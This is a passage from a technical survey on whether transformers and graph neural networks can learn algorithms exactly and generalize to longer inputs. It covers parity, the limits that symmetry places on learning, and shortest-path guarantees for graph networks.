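*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised learner. For each n, this learner considers transformers that have room for n symbols and are correct on every input up to length n/2. It picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends on the distance between positions.

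If one fixed algorithm computes the target at every length, and it uses positions only by looking at nearby symbols or by following a repeating pattern, such as every second symbol, then for every n beyond some threshold, the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to length n. The proof resembles the argument for the enumeration learner. Because the score stays bounded, the chosen transformers can run only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails at some length, so once the training strings are long enough to include a failure of each one, only correct algorithms remain.

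The theorem also comes with a test for showing that a task falls outside this class. When an input of 2N symbols is split in half, an algorithm in the class needs at most a constant times log N bits of information about the first half to process the second. Copying an arbitrary N-bit string requires all N bits, which exceeds this limit for large enough N, so copying is outside the class. The same reasoning excludes the addition of n-digit numbers. This test does not exclude parity, which needs only one bit about the first half. However, Huang and colleagues prove separately that parity has no program in their extended version of C-RASP, the counting language that Chen and colleagues also used. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for parity, though this alone does not prove that a transformer must fail.

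The researchers trained transformers on 17 simple languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers handled the longer strings in the 13 languages that have a program in this version of C-RASP, and failed on the four that provably have none. One of those four consists of the strings of a, b and e in which the last letter that isn't e is b. A recurrent network can recognise this language by remembering only the most recent letter that isn't e.

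The match is impressive, but the researchers chose each network's size and training settings by its accuracy at lengths up to 100, so the final test required less extrapolation than it appears. The theorem also assumes a learner that sees every short string and finds nearly the best score. It gives no value for the threshold, and there is probably no general formula for one, since Yang and colleagues proved that no computable length bound exists for C-RASP programs with two or more layers.

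### Counting instead of flipping

Liu and colleagues also studied which solution training produces when several are available. They trained transformers on 19 automata using random strings of 100 symbols. The training target was the correct state after every symbol, which gives more information than the final answer alone. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs scored over 99% on new random strings. Liu and colleagues call these solutions "shortcuts" because the networks use far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps, but a shortcut in this sense can be exactly right.

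The parity transformers, however, became less accurate as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and they did poorly on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. A random 100-bit string contains 75 or more 1s about once in 3.5 million, and training used at most a million strings. LSTMs remained perfectly accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the 1s and then apply a memorised rule for which counts are odd, which would be unreliable for counts that never appeared in training.

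Theory shows that some weights give the right answer on every 100-bit string, so the network's failure at length 100 is not a failure of representation. No training example contradicted a wrong answer for a count of 75, so training did not correct it. On much longer strings, the layer's limited width also prevents the network from representing a correct solution.

The earlier guarantee that 21 records of states identify a two-state automaton does not apply here, because it assumed that every candidate was a two-state automaton. A transformer can also represent counters that give the right state on typical strings and the wrong state on rare ones.

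Logic puzzles are a cleaner case of selection. György and colleagues describe experiments in which Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if–then rules. One method of generating puzzles picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows, while another first decides which statements are true and then writes rules consistent with them. Networks trained on either kind were nearly perfect on new puzzles of that kind but did no better than guessing on the other, even though the network could represent the correct procedure.

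### Rules that a symmetric learner cannot reach

For some combinations of learner and data, a short proof shows that the learner cannot find the right rule. Tupper and Shahriari (2016) explain the argument with an example in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* If the words AA, CC and EE are good, and GA, EH and RA are bad, most people would say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appears in the examples.

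Let D be the training data, and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner trained on D gives to the word w. Let τ change a second letter Y to Z and a second letter Z to Y, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The argument has two premises.

1. **The learner has the symmetry.** Applying τ to both the training data and the test word does not change the rating: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).
2. **The data have the symmetry.** Applying τ to the training data leaves them as they were: τ(D) = D.

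It follows that

$$L(D, \tau(w)) = L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w).$$

The learner therefore gives YZ the same rating as YY, and cannot learn a rule that separates them.

The second premise holds because no training word has Y or Z as its second letter. The first depends on the network and on how it receives the letters. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove it for feedforward networks trained by gradient descent, given a suitable encoding. In a one-hot encoding, each letter in each place has its own input, which is 1 if the letter is there and 0 otherwise. Swapping Y and Z in second place then amounts to swapping two columns of the first weight matrix. The random starting weights are equally likely with the columns swapped, and gradient descent updates both columns by the same formula. Training on the swapped data therefore has the same distribution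 of outcomes. The two ratings are equal on average over random starts, though a single network may by chance rate YY higher.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. In both papers, networks with one to three hidden layers trained on the 24 pairs AA to XX and 48 mismatched pairs, with 40 repetitions. In Tupper and Shahriari's one-hot experiment with a single hidden layer, AA scored close to 1, while YY and ZZ scored about 0.3, no better than mismatched pairs with new letters. Brugiapaglia and colleagues found the same failure when the letters' codes were random vectors, all perpendicular to one another. When each code instead had three 1s among 26 bits, YY scored higher than YZ on average, though far from perfectly. The proof does not cover this encoding. The codes of different letters overlap, so some of what the network learned about A to X carries over to Y and Z.

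The same argument applies to length. If a feedforward network has separate inputs for each place in the string and learns parity from strings of up to eight bits, the ninth place is always blank during training. Swapping 0 and 1 in that place leaves the training data unchanged, so on average over starting weights, the network gives the same answer to two nine-bit strings that differ only in the last bit. Those strings have opposite parity, so average accuracy on nine-bit strings is exactly 50%, whatever the number of training examples.

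The network can learn the rule only if one of the premises fails. One way is to include a word such as YY in the training examples. Another is to use a network that handles both letters of a word with the same weights, as a transformer does when it gives each symbol one vector wherever it occurs. Swapping Y and Z in second place only is then no longer a symmetry of the learner. Swapping them everywhere is harmless, because it turns YY into ZZ, which should get the same rating. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends Huang and colleagues' theorem in this direction, giving conditions under which transformers carry simple operations such as pattern matching over to entirely new symbols.

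### How many random examples break a symmetry

A single example can break a symmetry, but a random sample may have to be very large to include it. György and colleagues calculate how large for a task whose inputs are two m-bit numbers side by side. The rule to learn is either "left ≥ right" or "left > right". Both rules are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. They disagree only on ties, which make up a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of uniformly random inputs.

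With fewer than 2ᵐ⁻¹ random examples, the probability that at least one is a tie is below 1/2. If there is no tie, the two rules produce identical training sets, so any learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. For 20-bit numbers, no learner can be reliable on both rules with fewer than 524,288 random examples.

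If two rules in the class disagree with probability p, every learner with fewer than 1/(2p) examples fails on at least one rule in the class with probability at least 1/4. A learner could still succeed on ≥ by always choosing it. György and colleagues' next theorem rules this out for learners with no built-in preference between the symbols 0 and 1 or between the answers "yes" and "no". Exchanging 0 and 1 reverses the order of any two numbers, so "left ≥ right" becomes "left ≤ right". Exchanging "yes" and "no" then turns this into "left > right". Such a learner must therefore do equally well on both rules, so with fewer than 2ᵐ⁻¹ examples it fails on ≥ with probability at least 1/4.

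This applies to transformers that start from random weights and train on a yes-or-no task. It also applies to feedforward networks, where exchanging the two numbers has the same effect as exchanging 0 and 1 if the last layer's starting weights are symmetric around zero. It does not apply to learners with a built-in preference for one of the rules.

The barrier also depends on the examples being uniformly random. If half of them were ties, a few would be enough. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin learner, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, can recover any linear classifier on d bits exactly from at most 2d + 2 examples chosen for that classifier. They expect such a small set to be of little use to a neural network, which can represent far more functions that fit the examples.

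### Objections to aiming for exactness

György and colleagues conclude that researchers who want reliable reasoning should aim for exact learning directly, and they answer several objections.

One objection is that existing methods already work, and that bigger models and more benchmarks may eventually cover all the cases that matter. György and colleagues concede that this is possible, but reply that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable when systems have enough independence to cause a catastrophe, and that a clearly stated goal would speed up progress in any case.

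Another objection is that nobody can check exactness. Even comparing two m-bit numbers involves 2²ᵐ possible inputs, about a trillion for m = 20. Proponents of exactness reply that formal verification and deliberate searches for failures can help, and that exactness can guide the design of a learner even when nobody can confirm it.

A third objection is that a conventional program could do the logic, with the network only guiding its search. György and colleagues agree that this guarantees correct answers when the problem is already in symbolic form, as in chess or formal mathematics. When the problem is in ordinary language, a network has to translate it without error first. They cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of mathematical problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that didn't.

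The theorems support a narrower conclusion than the position presented with them. They assume random examples and, for results about a specific rule, a learner that favors neither that rule nor its mirror image. These assumptions fit a small network trained from scratch on random pairs, but not a language model, because its training text contained many uses of "at least" and "more than".

### When random seeds disagree

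*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) calls a prediction underdetermined when many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, the architecture and the loss function. A direct test is to train the same network again with other random seeds. If the copies fit the data equally well but give different outputs for an input, the prediction for that input is underdetermined.

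Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on noisy values of sin 4x, with x between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2, where they had no data. They agreed much more closely between 0 and 1, where they also had no data. Agreement between networks is weak evidence that the data determined the answer, since the networks share an inductive bias. Similarly, all of Price and colleagues' addition networks failed on sufficiently long carries, and all ReLU networks eventually continue in straight lines.

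Disagreement between networks is much more informative than agreement. The ten addition transformers described earlier fitted their training data equally well but differed greatly on longer sums. The data and the design therefore did not determine how a network would handle longer sums, and the differences came from the starting weights.

Training many copies takes a lot of computation, so Madras and colleagues developed an approximation that needs only one. They look for directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the training loss, so that each small step gives another network that fits the data about equally well. If g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, and the columns of the matrix U span these flat directions, the score is ‖Uᵀg‖. A high score means that the prediction changes easily along these directions. On four small datasets, the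 correlation between this score and the actual spread of predictions across 20 networks was between 0.50 and 0.87. None of the four was an algorithmic task. The method also finds only alternatives close to the trained weights, so a low score does not rule out a very different rule that fits equally well.

### Parity and the vanishing gradient

Some networks never fit the training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues note that, in many studies, transformers could not fit a training set of parity strings longer than a certain length. More data would not necessarily help, because the existing data may already be enough to determine the answer.

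Each rule discussed earlier gives the parity of a chosen subset S of 20 bits, and 25 random examples are usually enough to tell these rules apart. Gradient descent has difficulty finding S, even though Gaussian elimination can find it quickly by treating each example as a linear equation modulo 2.

To see why, let χ_S(x) be +1 if the chosen bits of x contain an even number of 1s and −1 otherwise. Let f be the network's output, and let the loss be half the squared error averaged over all strings of d bits. The gradient with respect to one weight θ is

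$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}[\,f(x)\,g(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\chi_S(x)\,g(x)\,], \qquad g(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The subset S appears only in the second term, so that term carries all the information about which rule is right. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the average of χ_S χ_T is 0. The 2ᵈ parities therefore behave like perpendicular directions of length 1, and together they span every function on d bits. By Pythagoras,

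$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\, g(x)]^2 = \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2].$$

The squared signals for the 2ᵈ subsets add up to E[g²], so their average is E[g²]/2ᵈ. A typical signal is therefore about 2^(−d/2) times the typical size of g. This ratio is about 0.001 for 20 bits. For 100 bits it is about 10⁻¹⁵, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

Sampling adds to the difficulty because a gradient estimated from B random examples has a relative error of about 1/√B. Detecting the part of the gradient that depends on the right subset therefore takes around 2ᵈ examples, or a million for d = 20 bits. With far fewer examples, the weights move in almost the same way whichever subset is right.

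This calculation averages over all subsets, so a particular design can still do well on the parity of a particular subset, such as the whole string. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* points out that a transformer that mostly ignores positions averages all the bits in its first layer. The answer then depends only on that average, which has n + 1 possible values, while there are 2ⁿ possible strings.

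Short strings also give a much stronger signal, about 0.35 for three bits. This probably helps to explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTM needed so few strings to learn parity when it received the shortest ones first. It may also explain why Liu and colleagues' transformers learned parity on 100-bit strings, while Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer failed at 20. Liu and colleagues trained their transformers on the correct state after every symbol, which includes the answers for all the short beginnings of the string, while Ebrahimi and colleagues trained theirs on final answers. When Liu and colleagues revealed only a random fraction of the states for a harder automaton, their transformers became unreliable as the fraction shrank, but LSTMs did not.

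Gradient descent can also be too slow to find the exact rule after it has fitted every example. György and colleagues chose a small training set for "left ≥ right" from which the maximum-margin classifier recovers the rule exactly. Gradient descent on a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss converges to that classifier, but in their simulations the time it took to learn the rule exactly grew exponentially with the number of bits.

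Finding the right weights faster would not always help. György and colleagues cite a case in which Guy Van den Broeck set a transformer's weights so that it solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, then trained it further on instances of the same problem. This training could destroy the exact solution. Since the network already had the right weights, the failure came from the loss function rather than from difficulty finding them.

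## Can the network's architecture make a few examples enough?

A network that can represent many wrong rules needs training data that contradict all of them, and random examples often don't. Designers can instead choose an architecture that can represent fewer wrong rules. Shortest paths are the best-studied case. Researchers have proved that for one kind of graph network, a few tiny training graphs determine its answers on much larger graphs.

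### Matching the network to the algorithm

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this idea algorithmic alignment. Their main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. A message-passing graph network already loops over rounds, nodes and neighbours, so it only has to learn the update at each node, a sum followed by a minimum. An ordinary feedforward network that receives the whole graph as a list of numbers has to learn the loops as well. Feedforward networks can represent every function that these graph networks can, so their disadvantage must be in learning.

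The definition makes this precise. Suppose a network has n learned modules, and replacing them with the functions f₁, …, fₙ turns the network into the target algorithm. Let C(fᵢ, ε, δ) be the number of examples from which a module learns fᵢ to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if

$$n\cdot \max_i\, C(f_i,\varepsilon,\delta)\ \le\ M.$$

A small M means every step is easy to learn. Xu and colleagues compare this measure to the length of the shortest program, except that the network's modules perform part of the computation.

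*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* proves that a network aligned at level M can learn the task from about M examples. The proof assumes that training handles the modules one after another and gives each module its own correct labels, which end-to-end training does not do. It also assumes that the test inputs come from the training distribution. For the sum of squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the bound on the number of examples is about ℓ² times larger for a feedforward network than for a graph network.

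The researchers trained the networks only on final answers and tuned each one until it fitted its training set perfectly. When asked for the difference in value between the most and least valuable objects in a set, a feedforward network got 9% right. Deep Sets, a design that applies one small network to each object separately and adds up the results, got 96%. When the researchers sorted the objects by value beforehand, the feedforward network got every answer right, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last. Another task was to find the two objects farthest apart, which requires comparing pairs. Deep Sets got only 21% right on this task, while graph networks, which process pairs, got over 90%.

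In a shortest-path game, the cost of each move was an unknown function that the networks also had to learn. Only graph networks with at least four rounds did well, scoring 94% with four rounds and 95% with seven. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets. Finding shortest paths is a case of dynamic programming, a family of methods that build an answer from the answers to smaller problems. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) covers the connection between dynamic programming and graph networks in more detail.

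Alignment in this sense reduces the number of examples needed, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network will work on larger graphs. ReLU networks extrapolate linearly beyond their training data, which helps a graph network that only has to learn a sum. This alone does not show that training finds the right sum.

### Eight tiny graphs and five weights

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove that for some networks it does, provided the training loss is low enough. They begin with about the simplest network that can perform one Bellman–Ford update. Each node v holds a number x_v, its current distance from the source. This is 0 for the source itself and a large number β for nodes that the algorithm has not reached, where β exceeds the total length of all the edges. Let e_uv be the length of the edge between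 u and v. Every node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so that it can keep its old value. The network computes

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(w_2 \min_{u\in N(v)} \sigma\big(W_{11}x_u + W_{12}e_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

The correct answer is the minimum of x_u + e_uv over the neighbours. The designers built the minimum into the network, so training only has to set the five weights W₁₁, W₁₂, w₂, b₁ and b₂.

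There are eight training graphs:

- In four of them, an edge of length a joins the source to one other node, with a = 2, 4, 6 or 8. The other node starts at β, and its correct new value is a.
- The other four are chains of three nodes, in which the first edge has length a = 10, 12, 14 or 16 and the second has length 0. Bellman–Ford has already taken one step, so the middle node holds a. The last node starts at β, and its correct new value is a.

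Suppose the network gets every node of these graphs right. In a one-edge graph, the second node takes the smaller of two candidates, one from itself and one from the source, so

$$\sigma\big(w_2\min\{\sigma(W_{11}\beta+b_1),\ \sigma(W_{12}a+b_1)\}+b_2\big)=a.$$

The candidate σ(W₁₁β + b₁) is the same in all four graphs. If it were the minimum in two of them, both would get the same answer, but their correct answers differ. It is therefore the minimum in at most one graph. By the same reasoning, σ(W₁₂a + b₁) can be 0 in at most one of the remaining graphs. That leaves at least two graphs in which neither σ changes its input, and there the equation becomes

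$$a = (w_2W_{12})\,a + (w_2b_1+b_2).$$

Since this holds for two different values of a, the slope w₂W₁₂ must be 1 and the constant w₂b₁ + b₂ must be 0. In the chains, the last node's candidates come from itself and from the middle node, across an edge of length 0. Now a enters through W₁₁ instead of W₁₂, and the same argument gives w₂W₁₁ = 1.

It remains to show that w₂ is positive and b₁ is at least 0. If w₂ were negative, W₁₁ and W₁₂ would be negative too. Because β is larger than a, σ(W₁₁β + b₁) would then be the minimum in all four one-edge graphs, so the network would give them all the same answer. If b₁ were negative, b₂ would have to be positive. The source's own candidate would then be σ(b₁) = 0, so its output would be b₂ instead of 0.

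Now take any other graph. Distances and edge lengths are never negative, so the inner σ never changes its input, and

$$h_v = \min_{u\in N(v)}\big(w_2W_{11}x_u + w_2W_{12}e_{uv}\big) + w_2b_1+b_2 = \min_{u\in N(v)}\,(x_u+e_{uv}).$$

This is exactly the Bellman–Ford update for graphs of any size. The eight graphs determine the function the network computes but not its weights. For example, w₂ = 1, W₁₁ = W₁₂ = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0 give the same outputs as w₂ = 2, W₁₁ = W₁₂ = 0.5, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = −6.

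Small training errors have little effect on accuracy. If the network's error at every node of the eight training graphs is below ε/20, then on any graph, its output for a node whose correct value is x lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε. For instance, if the training errors are below 0.005, ε is 0.1, and the output for a node whose correct value is 50 lies between 44.9 and 55.1.

Eight graphs are enough because the same five weights apply at every node, however large the graph. The formula can also express other rules, such as the minimum of 2x_u + 3e_uv + 1, but each of them gives a wrong answer on at least one of the eight graphs. None can be right on all small graphs and wrong only on large ones, as the parity shortcuts were on strings. The targets also help because each is the result of a single update rather than a finished search.

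### Larger networks and a penalty on weights

A more realistic network has thousands of weights, so it can fit a few small graphs in many wrong ways. Nerem and colleagues' main theorem therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average error} + \eta \times (\text{number of non-zero weights}).$$

The theorem covers networks of any width that take minima over neighbours and learn K steps of Bellman–Ford in L rounds, where L is at least K. Each round has two learned functions of m layers each, one that processes messages and one that updates nodes. The training set must contain certain small graphs, mostly chains of K + 1 edges. In each chain, the first edge has a length between 0 and 2K, one other edge has length 0 or 2K + 1, and the rest have length 0. The loss depends only on the distances after K steps, so the intermediate rounds have no training targets.

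The proof counts non-zero weights. A network can carry out K steps exactly with mL + mK + K of them, and the training graphs show that it cannot manage with fewer:

- To be accurate on a single edge of length 1, the update function needs at least one non-zero weight in each of its m layers, in each of the L rounds. That makes mL.
- To be accurate on another of the small graphs, the network needs K rounds in which messages depend on both a distance and an edge length. Each of these needs one non-zero weight per layer, plus an extra one in the first layer, where two numbers come in. That makes mK + K.

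With two rounds, two steps and two-layer functions, the total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 non-zero weights. The lowest possible loss is therefore 10η. The theorem assumes that training ends with a loss less than ε above this minimum, where ε is smaller than η. Even one surplus weight would add η to the loss, so the network has exactly ten non-zero weights. Round k then reduces to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u\in N(v)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}+\nu_k e_{uv}\big),$$

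with only two numbers, μ_k and ν_k, left to determine. The chains determine them up to a rescaling that cancels out, much as the eight graphs did for the five-weight network.

Every output on any graph is then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct K-step distance, where M is the number of nodes in the training graphs that the source can reach. The factor M appears because an average error of ε over M nodes could be an error of Mε at a single node. With M = 100 and ε = 0.0001, outputs are within 1% of the correct distance. The penalty, like the preference for few states in the parity example, is needed because the training graphs alone do not determine one function.

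Gradient descent cannot reduce a count of non-zero weights, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the count the same. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues therefore penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to push unneeded weights to zero. They trained a two-round network with 64 hidden units on two steps of Bellman–Ford. They added eight more small chains to the required graphs because this made training easier. The test set had 200 graphs, including some with up to 200 nodes in which every node connects to every other. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

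The trained weights also had the predicted form. In the first round, the network multiplied both distances and edge lengths by the same positive number c. In the second, it multiplied distances by 1/c and edge lengths by 1, so c cancelled out. *MINAR* (2026) repeats this training setup to study which weights in the trained network carry out the algorithm.

Nerem and colleagues also tested larger, sparse random graphs in which nodes had five neighbours on average. To compute six steps, they applied the two-step network three times in a row. These are the average relative errors:

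| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Even without the penalty, the two-step error did not grow with the size of these graphs, so the architecture accounts for much of the success. The penalty made the most difference when the network ran repeatedly. Repetition matters because the theorem covers only K steps, while a shortest path in a 1,000-node graph can have up to 999 edges. If an error of 0.4% compounded over 500 applications, the final distances would be off by a factor of about seven. The errors did not build up over three applications, but Nerem and colleagues did not report longer runs.

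### When a finite training set covers every graph

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition under which a finite training set is enough for graphs of every size. The condition requires a distance measure between inputs that has two properties.

1. Each network's output changes by at most B times the distance between two inputs, where B is a number that can be computed from the weights. This is called a Lipschitz bound.
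2. For any radius r, some finite set of inputs comes within r of every possible input. Such a set is a cover.

The target function f\* must also have a Lipschitz bound B\*, and networks with bounds no larger than B\* must be able to approximate it as closely as desired. The training set is a cover. The loss adds η·max(0, B − B\*) to the average error, where B is the network's Lipschitz bound, to penalise networks whose outputs can change too quickly.

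To see why this works, take any input x and let xᵢ be a training input within r of it. Then

$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le \underbrace{|f(x)-f(x_i)|}_{\le\, B r} + |f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)| + \underbrace{|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|}_{\le\, B^* r}.$$

A low loss makes the middle term small and keeps B close to B\* or below it. A fine enough cover makes r small. The error is then small on every input, not just on average.

Finitely many graphs can cover graphs of every size when each node takes a minimum over its neighbours. Suppose a node's neighbours differ only in the lengths of their edges, which lie between 0 and 100. Rounding each length to the nearest odd number changes it by at most 1 and leaves at most 50 different lengths. Duplicates don't affect a minimum, so a node with a million neighbours is within distance 1 of a node with at most 50. Wittig and colleagues prove that graph networks satisfy the condition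 if they combine messages by a minimum, a maximum, a mean or a suitably scaled sum, provided the numbers in the input are bounded.

The condition covers a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps. It also covers PageRank, which scores web pages by the links they receive, because a fixed number of steps gives the same accuracy on a graph of any size. With the common damping factor of 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01. The condition also covers problems that reduce to shortest paths, such as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. For knapsack, the number of items must be bounded, but the weight limit can be any size.

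A finite cover can still be far too big to train on. In the example with 50 possible lengths, a single round has 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible sets, or about 10¹⁵. Wittig and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for Bellman–Ford, with a training set of only K + 1 path graphs for K steps. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, with ε below 1/2, then every K-step distance x is correct to within ε(x + 1) on any graph. For a distance of 100 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 1.01.

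Their penalty is a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values, so gradient descent can minimise the loss that the theorem describes. But the network must have exactly K rounds, and each node must combine its messages into a single number. The penalty's strength and the edge lengths in the training graphs also grow exponentially with K, which could make the method impractical for long computations. Wittig and colleagues outline ways around this.

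In the experiments, a two-round network learned two steps from a few small graphs, mostly paths. Its average relative error (each error divided by the true distance plus 1) on varied test graphs was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. An ordinary penalty on absolute values gave errors of about 0.006, and a penalty on squared weights gave errors of up to 0.037 that varied widely between seeds. On two real scientific citation networks, the error was about 0.008. Applying the two-step network twice to get four steps gave errors of 0.004 on the varied graphs and 0.005 on purely random ones. A two-round network trained to predict three steps failed, with errors between 0.57 and 1.54, as the theory predicts, because each step needs its own round.

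These runs used a penalty strength of 0.1 and training edges of length 50, both far below the values the proof requires. So the method works under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, and the theorem does not fully explain why.

### What standard graph networks cannot learn

A standard message-passing network cannot learn some algorithms, however many examples it gets, because it treats two nodes identically if their surroundings look the same. For example, it cannot compute distances from a source node if nothing marks the source. In Wittig and colleagues' experiments, removing the mark raised the error from about 0.003 to between 0.82 and 0.99.

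Finding the total length of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the nodes, is harder still. For example, two graphs can each have six nodes, with an edge of length 1 or 10 between every pair. In the first graph, the edges of length 1 form a ring through all six nodes, so the shortest tree has length 5. In the second, they form two separate triangles, so the tree needs one long edge and has length 4 + 10 = 14. A standard network gives both graphs the same output because every node in either graph has two short edges and three long ones, all leading to nodes that have the same. Marking a single node is not enough for all graphs, but Wittig and colleagues prove that a more elaborate network, which marks each node in turn, can approximate the length of the shortest tree.

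Other functions are easy to represent but fall outside the guarantee. For example, a network that adds up messages can count a node's neighbours. But complete graphs of different sizes have different counts, so any distance that gives the count a Lipschitz bound must keep these graphs at least some minimum distance apart. Because there are infinitely many of them, they have no finite cover, which the guarantee requires. A network may still be able to learn to count neighbours, because this condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

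### Forcing the network into discrete states

In all these networks, nodes pass real numbers from round to round, so every output is slightly wrong. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, designed a network that can copy an algorithm exactly. It differs from an ordinary attention-based graph network in three ways.

- **Discrete states.** Every node and edge is always in one of a fixed number of states. After each round, the network scores the possible states and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Gradient descent needs smooth changes, so training begins with a blend of states and gradually sharpens it into a single choice.
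- **Hard attention.** Each node takes a message from exactly one neighbour. In ordinary attention, a node averages over its neighbours, and the weight on the right one can fade as their number grows.
- **Separate numbers.** Edge lengths and distances stay outside the states. They affect the computation only by showing which neighbour has the smallest or largest number, which settles the choice between neighbours with equally important states. The states then determine whether a simple fixed routine keeps, moves or adds the numbers.

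Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used hints to train the network on six graph problems, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and shortest paths. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes and the test graphs up to 1,600. On all six problems, the network got every node right in every test graph with each of five seeds. A single network trained on all the problems at once also got every node right.

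Ordinary graph networks did much worse at 1,600 nodes. In breadth-first search, the better of the two tested got 98.5% of nodes right but no whole graph. In depth-first search, it got only 23.1% of nodes right. Removing the discrete states from the new design lowered its results to the level of these networks.

Discrete states also allow a proof of correctness. What a node does next depends only on its own state, the state of the node whose message it receives, and the state of the edge between them. With two node states and two edge states, for example, there are only eight combinations. The researchers checked every possible transition in their trained networks against the reference algorithm, and checked that the networks always use the numbers to choose between equally important neighbours. Together, these finite checks guarantee correct behaviour on graphs of every size.

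The guarantee applies only to a trained network that passes the checks, and training may not produce one. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on breadth-first search without hints, none reached a perfect score on the validation graphs, even though the problem needs only two node states and two edge states. The best networks used their k states to record how far each node was from the start, and failed on nodes more than k steps away. A network with very few states has no room for such a record, so the researchers argue that a perfect score on varied enough graphs would imply that it had learned the right algorithm for every size. They therefore recommend searching for perfect networks with as few states as possible, which is again a preference for short descriptions.

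### How much must the designer already know?

Both shortest-path theorems depend on training graphs chosen with Bellman–Ford in mind. A short program can generate these graphs for any K. Nerem and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the training set also contains other graphs, but it gets weaker, because ten times as many training nodes require a loss ten times closer to the minimum for the same accuracy. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for algorithms in general shows only that a suitable training set exists. They add that finding one may take a great deal of computation, and they leave methods that draw training graphs at random to future work.

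The theorems also assume that training brings the loss close to its minimum, and neither paper proves that gradient descent does this. Nerem and colleagues respond that the loss itself can be used to check whether the guarantee applies. The minimum is known in advance, so anyone can compare a trained network's loss with it, without testing the network on large graphs. The training losses of the ten addition transformers described earlier provided no such guarantee. Nerem and colleagues also report that their trained two-step network met the theorem's conditions. But the evidence comes from small networks that learned two or three steps, often trained with different penalties from those in the theorems.

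The most serious limitation is that the designer must already know the kind of algorithm. In the five-weight network, the architecture supplies the minimum, the sum over one edge and the reuse of the same weights at every node, so the examples only rule out wrong coefficients and constants. Xu and colleagues built even more of the algorithm into a network that decides whether some subset of a set of numbers adds up to 0. They designed it to try every subset in turn, and it scored 98%, far above the other designs.

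A designer may have to supply a lot of knowledge about the algorithm, as with insertion sort. The network in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* connects neighbouring positions in a chain, receives the result of every comparison, and has six states that correspond to roles in the algorithm. It is also trained on the algorithm's recorded states. When training included a further signal for whether the current inner loop had finished, the network learned from lists of 16 numbers and sorted all the test lists of 64 and 128 correctly. Without that signal it sorted none, even at length 16, because training did not teach it to use the information it needed, which was already available to it. Applying the method to another algorithm would require a new graph, a new set of states and perhaps another signal of this kind.

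Xu and colleagues accept that alignment requires some knowledge of the algorithm's structure, and suggest searching over architectures automatically when nobody has that knowledge. Wittig and colleagues say they use textbook algorithms, which they do not want to replace, as a controlled setting for studying problems that have no known fast algorithm or whose algorithm is hard to fit into a trainable system. Nerem and colleagues add that a reliable learned step could become a component of a larger network.

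Sometimes a network's designers know only part of the algorithm. In Xu and colleagues' shortest-path game, the designers knew that the answer came from combining the costs of single moves, but the cost of each move was unknown, and the graph network learned it from the answers. Mohsenvand's pairwise networks required even less specific knowledge, since they used one general design for all 30 textbook algorithms, but they are not guaranteed to work on larger graphs.

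## What changes when training shows the intermediate steps?

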